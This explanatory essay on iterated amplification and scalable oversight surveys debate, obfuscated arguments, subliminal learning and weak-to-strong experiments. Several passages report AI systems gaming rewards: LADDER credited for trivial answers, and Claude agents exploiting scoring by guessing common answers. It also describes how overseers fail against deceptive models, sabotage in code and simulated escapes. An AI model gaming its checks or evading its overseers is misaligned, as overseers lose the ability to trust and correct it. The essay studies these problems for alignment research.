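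These gains all come at run time, and the model is no more capable afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also tried one round of training. They recorded a very large model, Qwen3-Coder, working recursively on 750 tasks, discarded attempts that scored zero or ended after a single turn, and trained a much smaller model on about 1,000 of the rest. The small model's scores on four other tests rose by a median of 28 per cent. The benchmark's scoring served as an external check on the training data. The small model learned from a stronger model, not from a team of its own copies, and it learned to delegate, whereas X learned to do without it.

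The large model's records contained frequent formatting mistakes. For instance, it misused the marker for a final answer in 16 per cent of turns. These mistakes harmed the small model until the researchers wrote a program to correct them. Formatting mistakes are easy to find and repair automatically, but a slight bias in the large model's judgement would not be.

Other researchers build delegation into the model's own output. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model can pause, call itself on a question in a fresh context, and continue once it has the answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies how a model can learn to do this while seeing only the part of the problem it is currently working on. The trained model still makes these calls whenever it answers a question, so this is also amplification at run time.

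### A million steps without an error

One small mistake can make a long task fail. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested how far division and voting could reduce this risk. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

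A separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, produced each move. Each call included the current position, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle. The system asked for the same move several times and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these tended to come from faulty reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

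The calculation behind this is simple if errors are independent and each right answer competes with only one wrong answer. Suppose a single answer is right with probability *p*, the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, and there are *s* steps. The chance of getting every step right is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

Without voting, a model that is wrong once in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of finishing, since it would make about 1,000 errors on the way. Requiring a lead of two votes raises its chance to 35 per cent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent.

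Voting helps only when the right answer is the most likely one. If the model were right about a step 40 per cent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes would reduce the chance of choosing correctly to about 23 per cent. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake. In the actual run, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

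The system used no external checker while it worked, but Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into moves. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan reliably, separately from whether they can invent one. They also tried a version that proposes and votes on ways to divide a problem, and reported promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They left open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide into small enough steps. The experiment involved no training, so this too was amplification only at run time.

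### Training on easier problems

In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) trained a model on practice problems it wrote itself. The problems were in integration, a part of calculus where answers are often hard to find but easy to check. The model wrote easier versions of a difficult problem, then easier versions of those, up to three levels down. It then trained on the whole collection by reinforcement learning.

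A model with three billion parameters improved from 1 to 82 per cent on undergraduate problems. A larger model scored 73 per cent on the qualifying test for an integration contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and 90 per cent when it could also practise on variants of each test question before answering. The researchers restored the model's original parameters after each question so that practice for one did not carry over to the next.

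LADDER does put what the model learns into its weights, but it differs from iterated amplification in two ways. The model doesn't combine the answers to the easier problems into an answer to the hard one. And the reward comes from a program that compares each answer with a numerical calculation at five random points, so the training signal is already available and doesn't have to be built up.

Even this checker was open to abuse. In early runs, the model sometimes got credit for trivial answers, such as writing the integration symbol itself, until the researchers added filters. The model was also a poor judge of difficulty. In one of the paper's examples, the original problem is

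∫ (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) dx

and the first "easier" version is

∫ x²/(x⁴ + 1) dx.

The original is in fact easier, because its denominator is (x² + 1)² and the fraction reduces to 1/(x² + 1). A misjudgement like this does little harm when a checker withholds the reward for wrong answers. In Christiano's scheme, a bad choice of subquestion could lead to a bad answer that the next model learns.

Training a model on its own successes may also stop producing improvements. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) examines this with a small language for transforming text, in which a program can check every answer exactly. The model trained on its own verified answers, without help from a stronger model. It improved, but its gains did not accelerate. In every training run, the original model solved more problems than the trained one when both had many attempts at each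 problem.

Suppose, for example, that the original model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems at any attempt. After training, it solves seven of them 90 per cent of the time and the other three never. Its expected score on the first attempt rises from 0.5 problems to 6.3. But after 100 attempts per problem, the original model will probably have solved all ten, and the trained model only seven. Training has made the model more reliable on some problems it could already solve occasionally and worse on others.

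Simonds and Yoshiyama claim that LADDER's gains go beyond what repeated attempts could achieve, so the two papers suggest different conclusions. But they used different tasks and models, so each result may not hold for the other's task. Iterated amplification might get past the limit if the team can regularly solve problems that a single model wouldn't solve even after many attempts. The score of 76.0 on the paired-list test suggests that teams can sometimes do much better than a single model. But turning such results into a more capable model, and then building a still better team from it, would take several rounds of training.

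### Deep Cogito's models

Deep Cogito, a company in San Francisco, says it has trained large models this way. Its *Cogito v1 Preview*, published in April 2025, introduced five models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters and said it had trained them by iterated distillation and amplification. For the amplification step, the company uses methods such as reasoning at length, checking answers and trying several times.

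The company said its models beat the best open models of the same size on most standard tests. A small team developed them in about 75 days, starting from existing Llama and Qwen models. VentureBeat reported evaluation results shared by the company rather than testing the models independently.

In July, Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) announced four more models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. The company trained the largest on both the quality of its reasoning and its final answers. It says this model matches a version of DeepSeek's R1 while using 60 per cent less reasoning, and that eight Cogito models together cost less than $3.5 million to train. The catalogue page *Deep Cogito*, from LLM Reference, lists a later version dated 19 November 2025.

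If these claims are accurate, the models are good for their size and cheap to produce. But the claims don't show how much of this is due to repeated amplification and distillation, because the company compared its models with others that had different training data and methods. A better test would train two copies of the same starting model on the same problems with the same computing power, but use repeated rounds of amplification and distillation on only one. An independent group could then test both after each round to see whether the gains continued.

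It is hard to tell from the label what a developer did. *SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a "Distillation and Amplification" method in which a smaller model learns from five million examples created with a DeepSeek model as teacher. This is mainly ordinary distillation from a stronger model, and Deep Cogito presents its own method as an alternative to that.

Deep Cogito calls its method an "alignment strategy", but the tests it reports measure capability, such as coding and the use of software tools. The company wants a model's ability to depend more on computing power and less on the limits of its original overseer. In its v1 post, the company says the method covers subjects where answers can't be checked automatically, but it doesn't explain who or what judges which answers are better.

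Shorter reasoning may also have a drawback for alignment. When a model works through a problem in writing, people can read the steps, although these may not reflect everything that influenced the answer. If the model has learned to go straight to the answer, people have less to inspect.

### Capability and alignment

The case that decomposition increases capability is fairly strong when a task divides cleanly, but weaker when dividing the task is the hard part. There is little independent evidence that the gains keep building over many rounds of training.

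Much less of this evidence bears on alignment. Each of the 2018 puzzles had one right answer, so the designers wanted only good performance, as in Go. There was no client for X to flatter or mislead, and X had nothing to gain by acting differently when unchecked. The experiments do support a narrower part of Christiano's argument, that a model can learn a task from the way its overseer divides questions and combines the answers.

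The book summaries came closer to a real test, because a good summary depends on people's judgement of what matters. But anyone could have read the book to check whether the judges had missed something important. No comparable check exists for the tasks that worried Christiano most, such as planning a transit system.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that dividing work into tiny steps could make AI safer. Each call to a model has a narrow purpose and sees little of the whole, so people can restrict and audit it more easily, and small models may be enough for most of the work. This is plausible, but moving discs between pegs gave the models no opportunity to do harm. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the copies make, so it would not remove a bias that most of them share. Narrow steps can also hide a harmful purpose, since a model that sees only one step may be unable to tell what the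 whole task is for.

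## Does alignment survive repeated rounds of amplification and distillation?

Each round of iterated amplification should pass alignment on to the next model, but training rarely copies anything perfectly. For example, suppose the first model always asks the client before doing something irreversible, and each round keeps 99 per cent of that habit, with nothing restoring the rest. After 50 rounds, the model would ask in about 61 per cent of the cases where it should, and after 200 rounds, in about 13 per cent. A 1 per cent loss would be easy to miss in any single round.

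### Correcting errors between rounds

Modest repairs would change this result a great deal. If the team also restored a tenth of whatever was missing each round, the figure would level off at about 92 per cent. But to make these repairs, somebody has to notice what is missing. The person, H, still has the original values but sees only a small part of the work. H relies on copies of the model, X, for the rest, and their judgement may have drifted in the same direction as the new model's.

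Christiano hoped that corrigibility would be largely self-correcting. A corrigible model that is slightly wrong about what its overseer wants will still help the overseer find the mistake, so the next model can be better. He compared this to a basin, where a ball that moves a little way from the bottom rolls back. Most other good qualities lack this tendency. For example, a model might know exactly which risks its client would accept, but if a later model got this slightly wrong, the wrong belief would give it no reason to look for the error.

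Critics doubt that the basin is wide enough. A model that learns from approval might get more of it by working quickly and a little carelessly, then gradually become more careless until it stops asking important questions. The researcher Wei Dai also worried that a model might change what people want while helping them work it out. In both cases the overseer keeps approving, so nobody has an obvious reason to step in.

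Christiano also proposed two ways to deal with failures by individual copies. In *reliability amplification*, several copies answer the same question and the team compares their answers. Suppose a job needs 2,000 answers and each copy randomly gives a harmful one once in 1,000 times. If one copy answers each question, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 86 per cent. If three copies answer each question and the majority decides, it falls to about 0.6 per cent. This triples the work, and Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the method. But the work need not triple again in every round, because X learns to give the majority's answer directly.

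Voting doesn't help with an input that makes every copy fail in the same way, such as a sentence that misleads any copy that reads it. *Security amplification* tries to prevent such failures by breaking information into pieces so small that few of them could do harm. If a copy could receive only messages of 20 binary digits, there would be about a million possible messages, and developers could test them all, which they couldn't do for a page of text. But each copy would then understand less of what it is working on.

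### Can harmless parts form a harmful whole?

In a 2018 critique, Yudkowsky argued that a team can carry out dangerous reasoning that none of its members sees. He used the philosopher John Searle's story of a person in a room who speaks only English and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The room can hold a conversation in Chinese, but the person inside doesn't understand it and couldn't use it to order a favourite dish. Similarly, kind people who each carried out one step of a huge calculation would have no influence on its purpose if none of them knew what it was for.

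Yudkowsky challenged Paul Christiano with an example in which each worker starts out knowing arithmetic, can learn some algebra, and stops working after a day. Together the workers have to invent Hessian-free optimization, a calculus-based technique for training neural networks. If they succeed, the understanding must lie in the way they are organized, because no worker has it. But then no worker can tell whether the technique is serving a good purpose. Yudkowsky was happier with a team of people who had years to think, and conceded that "a civilization of Pauls could do nice things".

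Christiano agreed that combining aligned agents doesn't guarantee an aligned system. He argued that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization (searching for whatever does best by some measure). He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat.

A team of AI copies might introduce misalignment by accident, because searching through more plans can make a harmful choice more likely even if none of the copies intends harm. Suppose the copies think of many plans, rate each one honestly, and choose the plan with the highest rating. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful but persuasive enough to get the top rating, a search through ten plans will include such a plan about 1 per cent of the time, while a search through 10,000 almost certainly will.

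H could forbid large searches like this, but they are also a good way to find excellent plans, so Christiano's reply works only if a team can become very capable without them. He saw this as a disagreement about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. Experiments since then have mostly measured whether teams get the right answer. This leaves Yudkowsky's objection largely untested, because a team could get the right answer by a method that none of its members would approve of.

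### Arguments that hide their flaws

A team's reasoning may also be too long for anyone to check in full. *Debate*, a related method, trains two copies of a model to argue over an answer in front of a human judge. If one copy recommends a holiday destination, the other might object that the client's passport won't be ready, and the first might reply that the client can pay for faster service. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, the researcher Beth Barnes compared this to following one path through the tree of questions in iterated amplification. If a skilled opponent chooses the path and still can't find a mistake, the judge has some reason to trust the whole tree.

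In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with this idea. They had people who knew physics debate physics questions before judges who knew much less. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, and defends this with two smaller claims:

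1. It has no prime factor below some number X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if the dishonest debater has chosen X well, the honest one can't tell which claim to attack. Whichever claim they discuss, the dishonest debater can split it again. After 20 splits there are about a million ranges of numbers, and almost none contain a factor. So when the judge sees the honest debater question one range, the claim about it is nearly always true.

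Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this exact trick to work in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust it. They were more concerned about a general method. To defend a false conclusion F, the debater picks a related statement A that an honest debater might also make and that has about an even chance of being true. The debater then claims that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Exactly one of these claims is false, but finding out which requires knowing whether A is true. The debater can defend each claim in the same way, and after many rounds one false claim is hidden among many true ones.

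An honest argument can look much the same. In the physics debates, some honest arguments already had around 30 steps when less than half of the tree was visible. Judges would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

The same thing can happen in iterated amplification. Barnes explained that the equivalent is dividing a question into subquestions, some of which the model can't answer. H may be unable to tell a tree that leads to a wrong answer from one that leads to a right answer without examining every branch, which would defeat the purpose of using the model.

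Some long arguments are still safe to trust. If an argument fails only when at least a tenth of its steps are wrong, checking 30 steps at random has about a 96 per cent chance of exposing a failure. If one wrong step in a million can ruin the argument, 30 checks will almost certainly miss it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can rely only on arguments that are fairly small or can tolerate some errors, and that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither.

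The problem arises because a model may reach an answer through a short calculation that it can't show to a person. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a version people could judge may be far too long for the model to write out. Some knowledge may not take the form of an argument. Barnes told Filan that debate is poor at extracting rules of thumb that worked throughout a model's training, because checking one properly could mean going back through all the training data.

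### Can a debater win without finding the flaw?

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the error. One model, the *prover*, divides a claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, estimates how likely the possible combinations of answers are, which gives a probability for each subclaim. The prover picks a subclaim to pursue and labels its probability too high or too low. It gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it is right, and loses points if it is wrong. The debate continues until it reaches a question that a person can judge.

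For example, a claim might be true only if all four of its subclaims are true. If both models can determine that one subclaim is false but not which one, the estimator can label the original claim false and give each subclaim a 75 per cent chance of being true. If the prover objects that 75 per cent is too low for the first subclaim, it gains 0.25 points when that subclaim is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 points when it is false, so on average it gains nothing. Under the old rules, an honest debater who could only guess would have had a one-in-four chance of choosing the right branch, and about a one-in-a-million chance of doing so ten times in a row.

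Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can match any dishonest prover on average, using an amount of computation that depends on how much the prover uses. An honest prover can also win, but only under two assumptions. The model must be able to correctly answer every question in its own argument, and the argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. In an argument with stability *ρ*, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ*ε.

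In the paper's example, a majority of studies support a drug. If two-thirds find that it works, *ρ* is 4, so a 1 per cent chance of error in each study creates at most a 4 per cent chance of reversing the majority. But for a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, *ρ* is 100, so a 1 per cent chance of error in each step could overturn the conclusion every time, if exactly one step always failed. The new rules reject arguments like this even when they are correct, which is safe but excludes many mathematical and technical arguments.

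Another limitation is the amount of computation required. The proven bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2 raised to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is 64 for two subclaims, 4,096 for four and about a billion for ten. Guaranteeing that training leads to correct answers requires a further factor of *ρ* raised to the power 2(*d* + 1) in a debate with *d* levels. With ten levels, this factor is about 8 if *ρ* is 1.1 but about 18 trillion if *ρ* is 4. A real estimator might need much less computation, but the guarantee is practical only for very stable arguments. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

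Barnes praised the mathematics but thought it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of the original problem. She had wanted a way to recognize good arguments that are long and fragile, and the new rules reject them. She suggested looking for rules that reveal whether the debaters would know where to find a flaw if there were one. In the RSA example, they would know where to find a flaw in the proof that the quick test works, but not in the claims about ranges of factors.

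### What the new model might learn instead

Even if the team's answers are good and people can check them, the model that learns from them may acquire a different goal. Yudkowsky compared this to asking for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether the program solves the cube, but much harder to test whether it also does something else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals.

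An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, since it would have no properties the person lacked. But Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A system that could imitate a person in every detail might therefore already be dangerously capable.

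Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He wanted an overseer more capable than the new model, with enough access to the model's internal workings to see why it chose an action. He also wanted methods for finding the situations in which the model would behave worst. If either turned out to be impossible, he wrote, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

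He thought gradual progress would make this kind of oversight easier, because the most capable aligned system available would never be far behind the one in training. Buck Shlegeris, who worked with Christiano on the 2018 paper, guessed Yudkowsky would answer that even if the first model were rather unintelligent, the learning process that produced it would have to be very powerful and might already produce hidden goals.

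Hubinger suggested two ways to build oversight into training. In one, *intermittent oversight*, H and the current copies inspect the new model every time the system updates the version it is learning from. They look inside the model and try to provoke bad behaviour. The inspecting team is always at least as capable as any team the model has learned to imitate, but the model could still surpass its inspectors by finding a more efficient way to do what the team does. Inspections also have to catch deception before the model gets good at hiding it.

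Hubinger thought it might be easier to check for a simpler property that rules out deception. One candidate is *myopia*, where a model chooses each answer only by how well it meets a fixed standard, such as matching what the human team would say, regardless of what the answer will lead to. Such a model would have no reason to give a good answer now to escape correction later.

His second proposal makes the inspection part of the training target. The model learns both to match the team's answers and to lower the team's estimate of the chance that it will do something catastrophic. This could prevent the model from becoming deceptive. But it also rewards the model for looking safe to the team, so passing the inspection would be weaker evidence of safety than passing one the model had never trained on. Developers could keep some tests out of training for this reason.

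### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can learn a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They called this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues lists of numbers. A "student" model trains on those numbers without seeing the instruction. The student then sometimes names cats as its favourite animal, and may begin its answers with cat puns.

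*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats the experiment with two small open models. The teacher and student start as the same model, and a filter removes any visible reference to the trait. The student then trains on 10,000 of the teacher's answers and responds to 50 questions about its preferences. According to the paper, the teacher's instruction acts much like a fixed push on the model's internal activity, and the student learns a similar push from the numbers in the teacher's answers.

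Traits other than favourite animals can also pass to the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which extends the research beyond language models, cites studies in which the student acquired *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. The paper also cautions that, in the animal experiments, a student that names owls may have picked up the idea of owls without the teacher's liking for them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that training can strengthen related traits that the teacher's instruction never mentioned.

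In the original experiments, the trait passed on only if teacher and student came from the same base model. A short calculation shows why this helps. Let the student's weights be θ, and let the teacher's be θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that gives the teacher its trait. On any input, their outputs differ by roughly *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and Δ is

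Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0.

The student's weights therefore move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its *J* is different and the argument fails.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also considers a shared starting point necessary, and cites findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examines whether the teacher's choice of numbers alone is enough to pass on a trait. In eleven small models, the teacher's first number became more predictable as the effect grew stronger during training. Another paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. It covers only open models, because OpenAI doesn't reveal how its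 fine-tuning service works.

Iterated amplification comes close to the conditions in which subliminal learning is strongest, since X trains on answers from a team made up largely of its own copies. H may also give the copies temporary instructions, such as telling one to argue for the cheapest transit system so that another can look for faults in its case. If the cat experiments are a good guide, X might learn a lasting preference for cheap designs, even if H removed every biased sentence from the final answers. Nobody has shown this happening over many rounds of amplification, and the team could try to prevent it by paraphrasing the answers before training. Paraphrasing might not remove every signal, but it would be simple to test.

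### Christiano's later view

By 2020, Christiano had become less confident that a team could uncover everything a model knows by dividing questions into steps. He had hoped that debate and iterated amplification could confirm any belief that had an argument people could follow, even one too long for anyone to read in full. Barnes and Christiano now called the original hope for debate "overly optimistic". They suggested finding ways to trust what a model had learned from data without requiring it to argue for each conclusion.

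Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. That December he published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. Their main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the screen still shows the diamond in place. The AI may contain the information that the diamond is gone, but its developers have to get it to report this.

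The developers could train the AI to answer questions about cases where they know the truth, but two very different habits would earn the same reward. The AI might learn to report what it knows, or to report what a person watching the screen would believe. The two habits give different answers only when the person is wrong, and in those cases the developers can't correct the AI.

In iterated amplification, the overseer was supposed to stay ahead of the model by working with copies of it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers this kind of help but doesn't assume it will be enough. Training might give the model knowledge that people and their AI assistants couldn't discover through their own research. Christiano was now looking for a method that would work even then, and he counted a proposal as a failure if he could describe a plausible case in which it wouldn't work. Iterated amplification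 fails by that standard, though it could still work in practice if such cases are rare.

In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, he still expected early powerful AI systems to carry out big projects by combining skills they had learned on shorter tasks that gave quick feedback. This prediction about how AI will become capable leaves open how people would find out what such a system knows.

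## Can a model supervise or align a more capable successor?

AI companies already use models to judge, test and retrain other models, though usually by simpler methods than iterated amplification. Supervision is harder when the successor is more capable than the model supervising it. Since 2018, researchers have looked for ways to help the overseer, and they have recently begun to use AI to do some of the alignment research.

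### From reward models to automated researchers

In November 2018, a month after Christiano and colleagues reported their puzzle experiments, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a related approach. A good reward for a task is often hard to write down, partly because users understand what they want only implicitly. In *reward modelling*, one model learns what to reward by interacting with a user, and another is trained to earn that reward.

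*Recursive reward modelling* extends this to tasks that people can't judge alone. According to *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, people train the first agent using only their own feedback. That agent then helps them judge the next one, which takes on harder tasks, and so on. To judge a plan for a transit system, for example, a person might have one trained agent check the costs and another look for errors in the traffic forecast.

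This is much like Hubinger's approval-based amplification, but it adds a second model that can go wrong. The survey warns that the feedback may be too poor to produce an accurate reward model, and that people need tools to prevent deception by both the reward model and the agent.

Researchers now use the term *scalable oversight* for methods of supervising models on tasks that people can't judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a very simple method. People who worked on difficult tasks while chatting with an unreliable language model did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it. A helper can therefore be useful even if it makes mistakes, as iterated amplification requires. However, the experiment didn't include training a new model on the answers people gave with the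 model's help.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, also from 2022, replaced some human judgements with AI feedback. People write a set of principles, a model uses them to compare answers, and training favours the answers it ranks higher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that the method still starts with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Like H′ in iterated amplification, the judging model can apply human standards far more often than people could. But the method doesn't divide hard questions into easier ones, and it doesn't ensure that the judge stays more capable than the model being trained.

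OpenAI announced a more ambitious plan in July 2023. Its new "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and have it work on aligning more capable systems. Like Christiano's proposal, the plan would use a modest aligned system to reach a stronger one, but the first system would do research as well as judge answers. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left. Some of the work continued elsewhere. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who co-wrote *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, later helped develop automated alignment researchers at Anthropic.

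### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Nobody can yet study how people would supervise superhuman models, so Burns and colleagues studied how a weak model supervises a strong one. They took these steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a large model, the "student", on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well the student could have done.

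The score is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of answers right, the large model trained on correct answers gets 80 per cent, and the student gets 74 per cent. The PGR is then (74 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.7. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as the model trained on correct answers, despite learning from flawed labels.

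A student model can outdo its supervisor because it learned much from text before it saw any labels. The labels only have to show it which task to apply that knowledge to. Similarly, an experienced cook can follow a recipe with mistakes in it and still make the intended dish. Iterated amplification tries to improve the supervision, whereas this approach accepts poor supervision and relies on the stronger model to generalize beyond it.

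The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What improved the result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence, which raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
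| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size | Adding models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training without labels |

The ChatGPT task, which is to predict which of two responses a person will prefer, matters most for alignment because developers use these predictions as the reward when they train a chatbot. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

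The researchers changed the training to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even ones that contradicted the labels. The student then copied fewer of its supervisor's errors. But the change made results slightly worse for smaller students, and it would also strengthen confident predictions that were wrong.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used a chain of models for the chess puzzles. The smallest model labelled examples for a larger one, which labelled examples for one larger still, and so on up to the largest. This resembles the small steps of iterated amplification, except that the supervisors worked without help. The chain improved the results most for the largest students. It helped only a little on the language tests and not at all on the ChatGPT task.

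### Why the test may be too easy

People wrote much of the strong models' training text, so it already included human-level work on many of the tasks. A superhuman model may have knowledge that nobody has written down, and training on flawed labels might be much less effective at drawing out that knowledge.

A superhuman model would also probably be very good at predicting what people think, while the students in the experiment had little reason to learn how a small model makes mistakes. Like the AI that guards the diamond in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the superhuman model might learn to output what its judge believes. This danger is greatest when the judge makes the same mistake consistently, because the model can learn that mistake as part of the task, whereas random mistakes largely cancel out over many examples.

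Too much training makes a student copy more of its supervisor's errors. With unlimited data, the student would reproduce the labels exactly and its PGR would fall to 0. When the gap between the models was wide, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned these errors. Stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on the ChatGPT task and 15 on the language tests. But finding that point requires the correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman task. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did.

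*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches similar conclusions mathematically. The main limits on the student are the quality of its weak teacher and the risk of training too long on the teacher's labels. The paper also proves that in some settings, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures only how many test answers the student model gets right, so these results concern ability. A student could recover the whole gap and still behave differently when nobody was checking.

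In April 2026, Anthropic reported giving the weak-to-strong problem to AI agents. Jengar (2026) says in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 per cent of the gap in five days, while human researchers recovered 23 per cent in seven. Anthropic concluded that automating this kind of research is already practical. A more cautious second-hand summary, *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, reports that the agents repeatedly exploited the scoring, in one case by guessing the most common answer to maths problems, and that the gains did not generalize.

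### When the overseer falls behind

Weak-to-strong experiments don't include a model that is trying to defeat its supervisor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied this case by having models play games in which one side was the overseer and the other tried to get past it.

They gave every model an Elo rating in each role, as chess players have. If the opponent's rating is *D* points above the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

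1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

An overseer that is 400 points behind therefore wins about one game in 11.

Skill at a particular game may rise quickly or slowly with general ability. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For each role in each game, they fitted a line relating skill to general ability, then used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher.

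| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work with other villagers to identify a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The debate result is barely better than tossing a coin. In general, success became less likely as the gap widened.

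Extra ability helped overseers more in Debate and Wargames, where more capable opponents gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, it helped attackers more. More capable attackers were no better at hiding a working backdoor, but they more often wrote one that worked. Engels and colleagues suggest designing oversight so that the overseer has an advantage from the start and gains more from extra ability than its opponent does.

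### A chain of overseers

A trusted model might do better to check a slightly stronger model, which could then check a stronger one still, than to check a much stronger model directly. Each check is easier because the gap in ability is smaller, but all the checks have to succeed.

Suppose the final model is 800 points ahead of the first overseer, and an overseer wins ten games out of 11 against an opponent of equal general ability. If each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, the formula gives these results:

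| Number of checks | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four checks are much better than one, but the chain still fails two times out of three. With eight checks, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. If the overseer had no advantage over an opponent of equal ability, a single check would be best. The estimates for the four games already assume the best number of checks.

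The calculation optimistically assumes that any model that fails to get past its overseer can be trusted to oversee the next one, but a model can lose a game and still have bad goals. It also assumes that the checks are independent, though Engels and colleagues acknowledge that in practice an error at one step could affect later ones. The models in their games attempted deception only because they were instructed to.

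Iterated amplification is supposed to avoid the gap by giving the overseer enough copies to stay ahead of the model in training. The overseers in these games had no such team, except for the villagers in Mafia. But a team may bring its own problems. Researchers at Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents.

### Claude as an alignment researcher

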